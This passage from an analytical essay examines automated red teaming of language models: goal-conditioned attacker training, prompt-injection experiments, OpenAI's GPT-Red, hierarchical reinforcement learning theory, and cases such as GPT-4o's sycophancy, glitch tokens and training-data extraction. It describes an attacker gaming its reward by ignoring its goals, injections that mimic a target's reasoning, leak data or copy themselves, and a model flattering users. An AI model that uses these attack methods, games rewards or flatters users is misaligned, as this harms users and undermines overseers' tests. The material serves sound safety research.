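The attacker could get more reward by ignoring the goal. Suppose it can draw an unsafe reply on an easy subject 96% of the time, as the plain single-stage attacker did. With the two judges weighted equally, it scores an average of 0.48 per attempt even if it never achieves the goal. If pursuing the goal scores 1 when the reply satisfies both judges and 0 otherwise, it has to work 48% of the time to match that average. At the 15% achieved, pursuing the goal would become the better strategy only if the general judge's share of the score fell from 50% to below 16%. This calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat,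 because a single attack can partly satisfy both judges, and an attacker that depended on the goal for its reward would probably achieve it more than 15% of the time.

Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two judges' scores instead of averaging them. The attacker could then no longer ignore its goal, but an off-goal failure would again receive almost no reward. This trade-off is hard to avoid as long as the reward depends on both judges. Rewarding off-goal failures encourages the attacker to find the easiest one and repeat it, the problem Padmakumar and colleagues described in the case of profanity.

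Testers can avoid it by training the attacker with the per-goal judge and then running the general judge over the logs, but this cannot recover failures that training has made rare.

### Why this experiment says little about bias

The single-stage and two-stage searches attacked the same target and faced the same general judge, as a test of the weak thesis requires. But in practice all the trained attackers pursued the moderation score, so the experiment compares more and less varied versions of much the same search. It cannot show what happens when an attacker actually keeps to its goals.

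The diversity scores compare the wording of attacks and don't count failure modes, so an attacker that inserts different goals into one question about a password thief will look fairly varied. The curiosity method's attacks also scored as fairly diverse, but Beutel and colleagues read them and found them rather uniform. Success rates can also hide a lack of variety. If a goal counts as achieved once any of the ten attempts succeeds, the plain single-stage attacker and the sequence-trained attackers all reach 100%, although one of them asked practically the same thing every time.

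The limited evidence favours the two-stage search. An attacker that repeats one question can hardly cover many failure modes, and the attackers with goals at least varied their subjects. But the per-goal judge seems to have contributed little to this variety. In a further test, the team removed parts of the reward one at a time. With the per-goal judge but no similarity term, the attacker behaved much like the plain single-stage one. Adding the similarity term increased diversity considerably. The team trained only one attacker for each combination, and results vary a lot between training runs, so these results are suggestive at best. If the finding holds up, the benefit came mostly from giving the attacker many different starting points, and much less from checking whether it achieved its goals.

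This may also explain why attackers trained on single attempts achieved their goals more often than those trained on sequences (15% versus 3%). The similarity term applies only to first attempts. After that, an attacker trained on sequences was rewarded for moving away from its earlier attacks, and only the neglected per-goal judge was there to keep it on topic. This is a guess, since the team doesn't explain the difference.

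### Prompt injection, where only the goal counts

The attackers did follow their goals in the prompt-injection task, where the per-goal judge alone determined the success score. The team trained the attackers on 4,664 examples of planting text in web pages, then tested them on 1,102 examples with new goals, where they planted text in the output of software tools that the target used. Prompting alone succeeded 2% of the time. The trained attackers succeeded 32% of the time after training on single attempts, 42% after training on sequences, and 35% with the style projection.

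Training reduced the overall diversity of the attacks only slightly, from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21, but it reduced style diversity more, from 0.78 to between 0.50 and 0.62. In the published examples, an attacker trained on single attempts makes the same polite request from the first attempt to the last, changing only what it asks the target to include. The subjects vary because the goals do, and almost all of the goals are to get the target to add something to its answer.

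Choosing goals first should cause the most bias in the prompt-injection experiment, since a failure other than the chosen goal earns no reward. The attackers there followed their goals, but the team ran no single-stage search for comparison. They say they couldn't, because there is no general reward for prompt injection. The unsafe-text experiment did include that comparison, but its attackers ignored their goals.

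The missing comparison may now be possible. A judge that read the user's request along with the reply could check whether the target did anything the user hadn't asked for. In 2024, such a judge might have made too many mistakes to be useful for training, but current models would probably make far fewer. They could still miss some attacks. If the user asked for useful links, for example, the judge could mistake an attacker's link for one of them.

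### Goals in GPT-Red's training

OpenAI's newer attacker, GPT-Red, works in far more realistic settings but depends just as much on stated goals. Wallace and colleagues first set the task, the goal and the place for the planted text. GPT-Red then usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It can test drafts on the target, see what the target does and revise them before submitting one final attack. Automatic checks give GPT-Red a score of zero if the attack breaks the scenario's rules. Otherwise, the target continues the user's task, and both models receive rewards.

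GPT-Red receives reward for achieving the goal, and the target receives reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The target's reward partly serves as a general judge, because it also penalises some failures that nobody listed as goals. If an attack misses its goal but confuses the target into botching the task, the target still loses reward, so training discourages that behaviour.

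Both checks could miss other off-goal failures. Suppose the goal is to make a coding assistant send a secret key to an outside address. The assistant instead copies the key into a file that everyone on the project can read, then finishes its work. GPT-Red gets no reward. Because the assistant resisted the attack as defined and completed its task, it gets its full reward unless some other check catches the leak. Training would then make the leak slightly more likely. Wallace and colleagues don't report any such case, and it may be rare, but the reward as they describe it wouldn't prevent it.

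For unsafe text, a rubric sets GPT-Red's reward by how close the reply is to the most harmful possible answer to the particular request. An unsafe reply on a different subject should therefore score low. GPT-Red gets no separate reward for unsafe text in general, so it can't increase its reward by ignoring its goal, as the earlier attackers did.

The checks on the attacks also limit what GPT-Red can find. They can require planted text to match the normal format of a tool's output, and they reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. These checks keep the attacks realistic and stop the attacker from cheating by editing things an outsider couldn't reach. But a target that misbehaves only when a tool returns garbled text would pass many of these tests, even though tools sometimes return garbled text without an attacker's involvement.

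### New strategies for old goals

GPT-Red and its targets train at the same time, an arrangement called self-play. When a target learns to resist the current strategy, the success rate of GPT-Red drops until GPT-Red finds another strategy. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did better against the target it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

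In self-play against a single target, the attacker also often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against many targets with different weaknesses helped. In one experiment, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses rather than relying on one attack that worked everywhere.

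This is variety in how the attacker reaches a goal. The best example is an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target mistakes the planted text for its earlier thoughts and acts on it. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attack, and according to Wallace and colleagues it worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The strategy was new to OpenAI, although other researchers found it independently at about the same time. Its results, such as making the target send private data to an outsider, were of a kind already on the list.

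A wider range of strategies might still help the attacker find unlisted failures. Different strategies disturb the target in different ways, so an attacker that uses twenty should cause more kinds of unexpected behaviour than one that uses two. Nobody seems to have tested this, though.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers by recreating a public competition in which people had planted instructions for AI models to follow. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%, as Wallace and colleagues report. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training, so its skill carried over to new goals. It seems to have carried over much better than in the experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, though the targets and goals were too different for a direct comparison.

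Part of the gap probably comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts first, and GPT-Red did better still.

However, the competition fixed the scenarios and goals beforehand for both people and models. It measured who was better at achieving a stated goal, the second stage of a two-stage search, so it couldn't show who was better at thinking of goals. The caveat from Wallace and colleagues that people might find scenarios GPT-Red might not is a footnote to this result. Testing it would require letting people and GPT-Red choose their own goals, then comparing the failure modes they found.

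Other tests had the same structure. In one, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The team chose three objectives for GPT-Red: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three on the real machine. In a test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one to another, but it could not choose the goals themselves.

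### How much a gap in the list matters for training

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to find faults in its models and to make them more robust. An incomplete list of goals may do less damage when it is used for improving robustness. Prompt injections all work because the target obeys text it should treat only as information. A model that learns to stop doing this while defending against 50 listed goals may also resist a goal that nobody listed.

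There is some evidence for this. Wallace and colleagues kept certain attacks, certain datasets and one whole area of work, coding with software tools, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model still resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. That result is weaker evidence about unlisted failures, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and the competition's goals were again fixed.

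The argument applies only to failures that share a cause with those on the list. It gives no reason to expect that GPT-5.6 would stop making up a helpline number, since a chatbot can do that without following hidden instructions. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and unsafe text, so training has been uneven even across the listed goals.

Developers can add a goal to such a system after discovering a new kind of attack. In June 2026, OpenAI found prompt injections that copy themselves. For example, an instruction planted in an email can make an AI assistant quote the entire email in its reply, which carries the instruction to the next person's assistant. In the training that produced these injections, the attacker had its usual kind of goal plus a second one, to make the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it, according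 to OpenAI's description quoted in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations, and that its examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, apparently because it didn't want to rely on robustness to other goals carrying over.

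Neither report explains where the additional goal came from. Computer worms have existed since the 1980s, so someone may have thought of the AI equivalent and added it to the list. That would show that people can foresee a failure that earlier lists had left out. Or someone may have noticed an off-goal failure, in which an injection copied itself during an attempt at another goal. That would be direct evidence that a two-stage search can find failures nobody had stated, as long as someone reads its output.

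## What hierarchical reinforcement learning shows about splitting goals from actions

The red-teaming experiments don't show what testers lose by fixing the goals first. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a similar split between goals and actions since the 1990s, mostly with simulated robots and mazes, and have proved several results about what is lost by separating the two.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, gets a reward (often zero) and ends up in a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average. Learning an optimal policy is slow when the reward comes only after hundreds of actions, because it is hard to tell which actions mattered. Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses two policies. The high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as leaving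 the room, and the low-level policy picks the actions that achieve it. The high-level policy then picks another subgoal, so it makes far fewer decisions than an agent that chooses every action.

In two-stage red teaming, the goal proposer corresponds to the high level and the attacker to the low level. Writing an attack is the action, and the target's reply is the new state.

### Leaving by the wrong door

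A hierarchy speeds up learning by ruling out some behaviour, which may include the best behaviour. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes three standards. An optimal policy is the best of all possible policies. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best of those the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy only has to do each subtask as well as possible without regard to the rest of the task, given how the agent carries out any smaller subtasks inside it. This is the weakest standard, since an agent can do a subtask perfectly and still end up badly placed for the next one.

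His example has two rooms side by side, connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and loses one point per move. The programmer splits the task into leaving the left room and going to the goal, and also has to assign a value to each way of finishing a subtask. The obvious choice is to give both doors a value of zero.

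The robot then learns to take the nearest door. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper. Going through the lower door takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, while the upper door takes 5 + 2 = 7. The robot still chooses the lower door because it compares only its distances to the doors. Its policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the same two subtasks also allow it to leave by the upper door.

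Changing the doors' values corrects the error. If the upper door is worth −2 and the lower one −6, the robot compares −5 − 2 = −7 with −3 − 6 = −9 and goes up.

A per-goal judge also gives every successful attack the same reward, whatever else the reply contains. The attacker therefore settles on the easiest attack that succeeds, and rewarding a more revealing one would require a general judge.

The repair also requires knowing what lies beyond each door. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts by guessing this, solves the task, corrects the guesses from the result and repeats. It eventually produces a hierarchically optimal policy, but isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without a hierarchy. For red teaming, this would mean training an attacker, examining everything its attacks caused, revising the rewards and training it again.

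Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn each subtask without regard to where it will be used, then reuse what it learned elsewhere. In his experiments, his method learned much faster than one without a hierarchy. An attacker that accepts any goal is appealing for the same reasons.

### A goal in the middle of a room

The robot had suitable subtasks, and its only error was in how it valued their endings. The loss is more serious when no available subtask leads to the right place, which is closer to the problem of a failure missing from the list of goals.

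Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, analysed this case using options. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. A robot's option for opening doors, for example, might start only where there is a door, make the robot reach for the handle and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that lasts one step.

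One test of options used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two options, one leading to each of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options produced a complete, optimal plan after two rounds of calculation. After two rounds of planning with single steps, most cells in the grid still had their arbitrary starting values.

They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could never completely solve this task, because each of them ends in a hallway. An agent learning by trial and error with only these options could at best move back and forth between hallways and sometimes reach the goal by chance along the way.

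An attacker can stumble on an off-goal failure in much the same way, but a per-goal judge gives it no reward for doing so. The agent in the maze was rewarded whenever it crossed the goal, whichever option it was following.

A simple solution to the maze problem is to let the agent choose single steps as well as hallway options. The agent can then follow any policy again, so the best achievable reward returns to the true optimum. In the experiment with the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with both kinds of choice also found the goal much sooner than one with only single steps.

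The equivalent in red teaming is to run some attacks without a goal. Suppose a search makes 1,000 of its 10,000 attempts this way, and a general judge recognises every failure. If an unlisted failure occurs in one of every 500 goal-free attempts, the search has an 86% chance of finding it (1 − 0.998^1,000). If it occurs in one of every 50,000, the chance is only 2%. So goal-free attacks can in principle find unlisted failures, but a search with a limited number of attempts is likely to miss rare ones. An attacker that trains on these attacks may also converge on the easiest failure, as in a single-stage search.

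Mixing options with single steps may also slow learning, according to Dietterich, who points out that it is then hard to prove anything about how much options speed it up. He cites *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 1998), which studies a planning method called value iteration. The method starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the value of the best available choice. If the guesses start too high, extra choices can't bring them down any faster, because adding choices never lowers the value of the best one.

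In their maze, a round of calculation took 0.12 seconds with single steps and options together, and 0.045 seconds with single steps alone. But when the guesses started on the other side of the true values, the combined set reached a good plan sooner despite its slower rounds. Whether combining them helps therefore depends on details of the problem that the optimality result doesn't cover.

Sutton and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, letting the agent abandon an option partway through. In one task, the agent had to cross an open area using seven options, each leading to a landmark. Following every option to its end took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. When the agent could switch as soon as another option looked better, it took a more direct path and needed 474 steps, eliminating almost three quarters of the extra steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that switching this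 way never makes a policy worse, provided that the agent knows the true values of its options.

If the target revealed a phone number, an attacker with this freedom could drop the car goal and try to get more numbers. But the agent in the experiment could only switch to another of the seven landmarks. An attacker that could only switch between listed goals would have no reason to follow up a failure that wasn't described by any goal on the list.

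### A bound on the loss

These examples show that a restricted set of subgoals can be costly, but not how costly. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper limit. In the simplest version of their result, the high level picks a new goal at every step, and the low level turns each goal into an action. The loss is the greatest difference, over all starting states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best policy that works through goals. It satisfies

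loss ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the size of the largest reward a single step can bring. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

The key quantity, ε, measures how far the agent can fall short of reproducing an action's effect by choosing a goal. For each action in each state, the error is the largest difference in the probability of any next event between taking the action and choosing the goal that best matches it. ε is the largest of these errors across all actions and states.

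With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, C is 180 R_max and the loss is at most 1.8 R_max. Total reward can range from −10 R_max to 10 R_max, so the guarantee is fairly strong. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the maximum loss rises to 198 R_max. Total reward then spans a range of 200 R_max, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller in both cases. Nachum and colleagues also proved a version for goals that stay in place for several steps.

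A single attack followed by a single reply is easier to analyse, because errors can't build up over time. If the probabilities differ by at most ε, the expected reward differs by at most 2εR_max, or 0.02 R_max when ε is 0.01. The question is then whether a list of failure goals could make ε that small.

The theorem favours lists of goals in one respect, because the agent has to reproduce only the *effect* of each action. If a thousand differently worded attacks draw the same reply, one goal that leads to that reply is enough, so whoever writes the list doesn't have to foresee the attacks.

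But ε is a worst case, so it is close to 1 if even one attack reliably causes something that no goal can bring about. The theorem then guarantees nothing, however well the list covers everything else. An unlisted failure that occurs only by accident during attempts at other goals would have this effect.

A small ε can also hide rare failures. Suppose an attack makes a chatbot give out a stranger's phone number once in 200 attempts, and the closest goal leads to the same replies except that the phone number never appears. The probabilities differ by 0.005, which is within an ε of 0.01. The expected reward barely changes, but the search can no longer find the failure.

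Hauskrecht and colleagues show how much computation it can take to build a set of subgoals with a guarantee. Their most thorough method prepares a separate policy for every combination of values that a room's exits might have. With ten possible values per exit, a room with two exits could require 100 policies and a room with five could require 100,000. Many of these would be identical, but the method still takes a lot of computation. In practice, they used one policy for each exit and one for staying in the room. On three mazes, with single steps still available in the room that contained the goal, average costs were 1% to 14% higher than with single steps everywhere. An incomplete set of subgoals can therefore do well when the problem suits it.

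### Reaching every subgoal and still doing badly

Hauskrecht and colleagues noticed a gap in the set of policies that took less computation. The set had a policy for each door, but none for going to whichever door was nearest. If the robot set out for one door and slipped towards the other, it would turn back towards the first, even if both doors were equally good.

Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which splitting goals from actions roughly halves an agent's reward. The agent has about 100 steps and a row of doors. It has an even chance of getting through each door it tries, and once it is through, it collects one point per step for the rest of the episode. The best policy tries each door in turn and earns nearly 100 points. A hierarchical agent picks the first door as its subgoal and can't pick another until it has succeeded.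 If it misses that door, it has to go to the end of the row and start again, by which time the episode is almost over. It therefore averages about 50 points, even though its low-level policy for reaching the first door is optimal.

In another example, the agent can reliably reach whichever of two equally valuable exits it chooses, but this takes 50 steps. A shortcut takes two steps and leads to one of them at random. The best policy uses the shortcut, since either exit will do. An agent that has committed to one exit takes the slow route and again gets only about half of the possible reward.

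An attacker with a fixed goal can waste effort in the same way, because it keeps trying for the car even after getting the chatbot to reveal a phone number that the tester would value just as much. Making the attacker better at achieving its goals wouldn't help. Chua and colleagues show that this kind of loss disappears if each action within a room always has the same result and the task fits the hierarchy in other respects. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attacker can't count on the same message getting the same reply.

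Chua and colleagues also prove a result that favours hierarchies, using a tree of left-or-right choices W levels deep. Nearly every path through the tree leads to a gate half of the time, but one path does so slightly more often. At the gate, one of two actions earns a reward. An agent that has learned the best path from earlier tasks only has to find out which action earns the reward. An agent without this knowledge also has to explore the tree, and in the worst case it loses about 2^(W/2) times as much reward while learning. For a tree 20 levels deep, that is roughly 1,000 times as much.

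Some failures of language models may be at the end of such paths, for example if they occur only after a particular series of messages. A single-stage search could take very long to find them. But the advantage in the tree comes from knowing the path, and stating a goal doesn't reveal the path. The nearest equivalent in red teaming is an attacker that has already practised on similar goals.

### Putting subgoals into words

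A programmer can check whether every door in a maze has a subgoal because the number of doors is known. No one has a complete list of the ways a chatbot can fail, so red teamers can't check their goals the same way. They write those goals in ordinary language, as some researchers have done in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to find apples behind locked gates in a simulated 3D world. They first recorded pairs of people in which one person typed instructions and the other carried them out. The low-level policy learned to follow instructions, and the high-level policy learned to write a new one every eight steps. A similar agent without a hierarchy learned only the easier tasks.

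They call language "a lossy channel" because a description of what someone did leaves out most of the detail. But they argue that language can still express the great majority of the ideas, goals and behaviours that matter to people. They chose language for this reason, but didn't test the claim separately.

The argument applies fairly well to red teaming, since a failure worth reporting usually matters to somebody. But being able to describe a failure in language doesn't help anyone think of it beforehand. Details can also matter more in red teaming than in finding apples. If a failure occurs only with one odd arrangement of text, the attacker can't work out that arrangement from a goal that describes only the result.

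Nachum and colleagues describe a similar problem with numerical goals. If each goal specifies the complete state the agent should reach, no information is lost, but the goals are unwieldy when the state is something like a full camera image. More compact goals are easier to choose but may leave some subtasks impossible to express. Similarly, a red-teaming goal that spelled out the target's entire reply would lose no information, but the tester would already have to know what the failure looked like to write it.

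Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a setup that closely resembles a per-goal judge. Their agent pushed coloured objects around a simulated scene. Each instruction described an arrangement of objects, and a program checked whether the scene matched it. The word structure of the instructions helped the agent generalise to new ones. In one test, the agent trained only on instructions without the word "red" in their first half, and was then tested on instructions with "red" in that position. It completed about 8 of the new instructions per episode, compared with 20 of the kind it had trained on. An agent given the same information without word structure completed fewer than one new instruction per episode.

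When the agent failed to carry out an instruction, the same team used a program to describe the resulting scene and counted the attempt as a success at producing that scene. Without this relabelling, the agent got too few rewards to learn well. In a related method from Sutton and colleagues, an agent learned the value of options it had never chosen by using steps that those options would also have taken.

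A red-teaming system could do the same with failures it wasn't aiming for. If an attack about cars got the target to reveal a phone number, a second model could write the goal "gives out a stranger's number" afterwards and record the attack as a success for that goal. The attacker could then learn to cause the failure deliberately, even though nobody had listed it in advance.

How well this worked would depend on the model that writes the descriptions. Writing them was easy in the experiment with coloured objects because the program had data on every object and a small, fixed set of statements about them. No such set exists for a chatbot's replies, and most true descriptions of a reply ("mentions tomatoes") don't describe failures. A model that could pick out the descriptions of failures would essentially be a general judge.

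### Keeping the best attack and losing the rest

All these results concern lost reward, whereas red teaming is about coverage. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failure modes, and testers give the worst a score of 1 and the others 0.9. A list that contains only the worst failure loses no reward, because the attacker can still earn the highest score every time, but it covers only 1% of the failure modes.

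The bound by Nachum and colleagues doesn't rule this out. If ε were small, the goals could reproduce most of the other 99 failure modes, missing only very rare ones. But the theorem shows that a small ε guarantees a small loss of reward, not the converse, so a tester can't conclude from a high success rate that the list covers many failure modes.

Two-stage red teaming also usually has no higher goal that could show the list of failures is wrong, because causing those failures is the whole task. In the two-room example, the robot's subgoals are steps towards a final goal, so the longer route shows that choosing the lower door was a mistake.

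In principle, testers could make coverage the final goal by using it as the reward. The search would earn one point for each *new* failure mode, and the state would include a record of those found so far. The result about options would then apply. The best coverage achievable with a restricted set of goals could never exceed the best achievable with all attacks available, and adding goal-free attacks would recover any lost coverage.

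However, with 100 failure modes, the record could take 2^100 forms, far too many for the planning methods used in the mazes. The search would also need a judge that could tell new kinds of failure from old ones, as does Li and colleagues' stopping rule. The theory therefore shows how a list of goals can limit coverage, but not how much coverage real lists lose. It also compares the best possible policies, whereas a single-stage search that has collapsed onto one question is far from optimal.

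### When the high level learns from results

In most hierarchical reinforcement learning, the high-level policy changes with experience, so the agent stops choosing subgoals that bring little reward. In the systems of Beutel and colleagues, the distribution of goals stays the same throughout training, which makes them a rather extreme case of splitting goals from actions.

The experiment with apples and gates shows how much this learning can matter. The high-level policy learned both by imitating people's instructions and from the reward for finding the apple. When Ahuja and colleagues removed either the imitation or the reward, the agent failed to learn any of the tasks in the time available. Imitation gave the high-level policy sensible subgoals to start from, and it learned from the reward which ones worked with this low-level policy. In the harder tasks, for example, the high-level policy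 often issued the instruction "Drop it", possibly to correct the low-level policy after it had picked up the wrong object.

More recent systems usually get their first subgoals from a language model. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) used one only at the start of training, for a text game about crafting items. The model received 50 examples of people playing and wrote a program that divided the games into subgoals. Lu and colleagues say these subgoals weren't the best possible, because the model never interacted with the game. A goal proposer that has never received the target model's replies has the same limitation.

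They then trained the high-level policy on whether it completed the game, so it could depart from the original subgoals. The system succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier system that kept querying a language model, and took 3 seconds per game instead of 164. The difference in success is small, and the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of learning from results.

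*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement. A language model proposes several complete sets of subgoals, a separate agent trains on each, and the set that earns the most reward becomes permanent. Red teamers could compare several lists of goals in the same way. But they would have to choose the list that revealed the most failure modes, because choosing by success rate would favour the list with the easiest goals.

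Other systems keep adjusting both levels. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model picks subgoals for a low-level policy. The policy practises the subgoals it is given, and the skills it learns affect which subgoals are worth picking next. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model writes a subgoal, decides at each turn whether to keep it, and chooses the next action. Training assigns credit separately to each of these decisions, so it can discourage a poor subgoal even if the model pursued it competently.

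The boundary between single-stage and two-stage searches may also be unclear. According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language models can develop a hierarchy during reinforcement learning even if nobody builds one in. They first improve at routine steps and later at planning. An attacker that reasons before it writes might therefore set its own goals, even if its developers gave it none. Those goals could be as narrow as a list written beforehand, but the attacker could change them after seeing a reply.

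Letting a goal proposer learn from results wouldn't necessarily improve coverage. If it were rewarded for each success, it could settle on profanity, just as an attacker can, whereas sampling from a fixed list would at least keep producing the harder goals. Learning would improve coverage only if the proposer were rewarded for failures that nobody had found yet, because profanity would then be rewarded only once and the proposer would have to choose other goals.

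## AI failures that no test had set as a goal

The theory doesn't show how often real lists of goals leave out failures that matter. One way to find out is to take failures discovered by other means and check whether anyone had tested for them. Developers rarely publish their full lists, but several have explained after a failure what their tests covered.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

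OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update had passed. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered potential harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a launch tracked sycophancy.

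Anyone could have listed this failure. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers elsewhere had published papers on it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company also had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made them part of its launch process. The case therefore supports the weak thesis but not the strong one. The failure's p(g) was at or near zero because nobody had copied it from the Model Spec into the test goals, and a goal proposer with the Model Spec in its prompt would probably have included it.

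Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were concerned mostly about its tone and style, and they had no measurement to weigh against the good test results. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were much like the programmers who couldn't name a criterion until they had seen outputs that broke it, except that here the criterion already existed.

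A single-stage search would probably not have done better. OpenAI thinks the sycophancy came partly from a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping it in check. A general judge built from such ratings would have rated flattery as a good response. A safety classifier for hate or violence would have missed most of it too.

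OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Sycophancy is now commonly included in lists of failures. For example, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) measures it with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer praises the user's instinct.

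### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. When asked to repeat one of these strings, GPT-3 might produce an unrelated word, avoid the request or insult the user. Rumbelow and Watkins called this a "previously undocumented failure mode", and people now call the strings glitch tokens.

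The two researchers were sorting tokens into clusters by their embeddings, not testing for faults of this kind, when a few odd strings kept turning up near the centres of clusters that otherwise made sense. They explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that these strings were the closest to the average embedding of all 50,257 tokens that the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share.

The usual explanation is a mismatch between two collections of text. Developers choose the tokens by finding common strings in one collection, then train the model on another. If a string is common in the first and almost absent from the second, the model has a token for it but learns very little about it. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) describes the same problem in GPT-4. The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting.

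Some people had noticed the failure before Rumbelow and Watkins but treated it as a curiosity. In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one person suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a fun exercise. Another was already using the odd replies to tell models apart, since some reliably answered "distribute" and another "disperse".

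A tester could have written the goal "fails to repeat a word supplied by the user", and a program could have checked it. Presumably nobody did because repeating a word seemed too easy to be worth testing. The attacker would also have needed to use one of the strings that cause the failure. If 100 of the 50,257 tokens were faulty, a program that asked the model to repeat 1,000 random tokens would have an 86% chance of hitting at least one. An attacker that writes ordinary sentences would almost never use such a string, and if it were a similar model, it might not be able to write one at all. Trying every token would have worked better than either kind of search by a language model.

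### Training data behind a repeated word

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped following its chatbot training when asked to repeat a word indefinitely. After many repetitions, it switched to other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. The team recovered over 10,000 distinct passages with $200 of queries.

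One of the researchers noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for an unrelated paper. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team didn't understand it until 31 July, when they compared the output with a public collection of training text and found long matches. Other people discovered the same trick independently in early August but didn't recognise the text as training data.

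Unlike the inability to repeat odd strings, leaking training data was already a well-known failure. Researchers had several tests for it, and OpenAI had trained its models to avoid it. The team ran a standard test on ChatGPT, prompting it with random fragments of text and collecting 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. ChatGPT therefore seemed to leak very little, but the repeated word raised the rate about 150-fold. The testers had this goal on their list but lacked an attack that worked, so its π(f|g) in the formula was tiny.

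The copying was also very hard to recognise, because a copied paragraph looks like any other and a judge can identify it only by finding the original. Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of web text to check for originals, and indexing and searching it took three weeks on a powerful machine. Without such an index, neither a per-goal judge nor a general judge would have recognised most of the copying, even though this kind of failure was already well known.

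The same team showed that a weak judge can miss many successful attacks. Earlier researchers had attacked GPT-2 and verified about 600 copied passages through manual web searches. With automatic matching, Nasr and colleagues found 165,628 different copied strings of 50 tokens in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the amounts of output differed and one long passage contains many such strings. But the team concluded from its work on open models that earlier attacks had mostly succeeded, though nobody had been able to confirm it.

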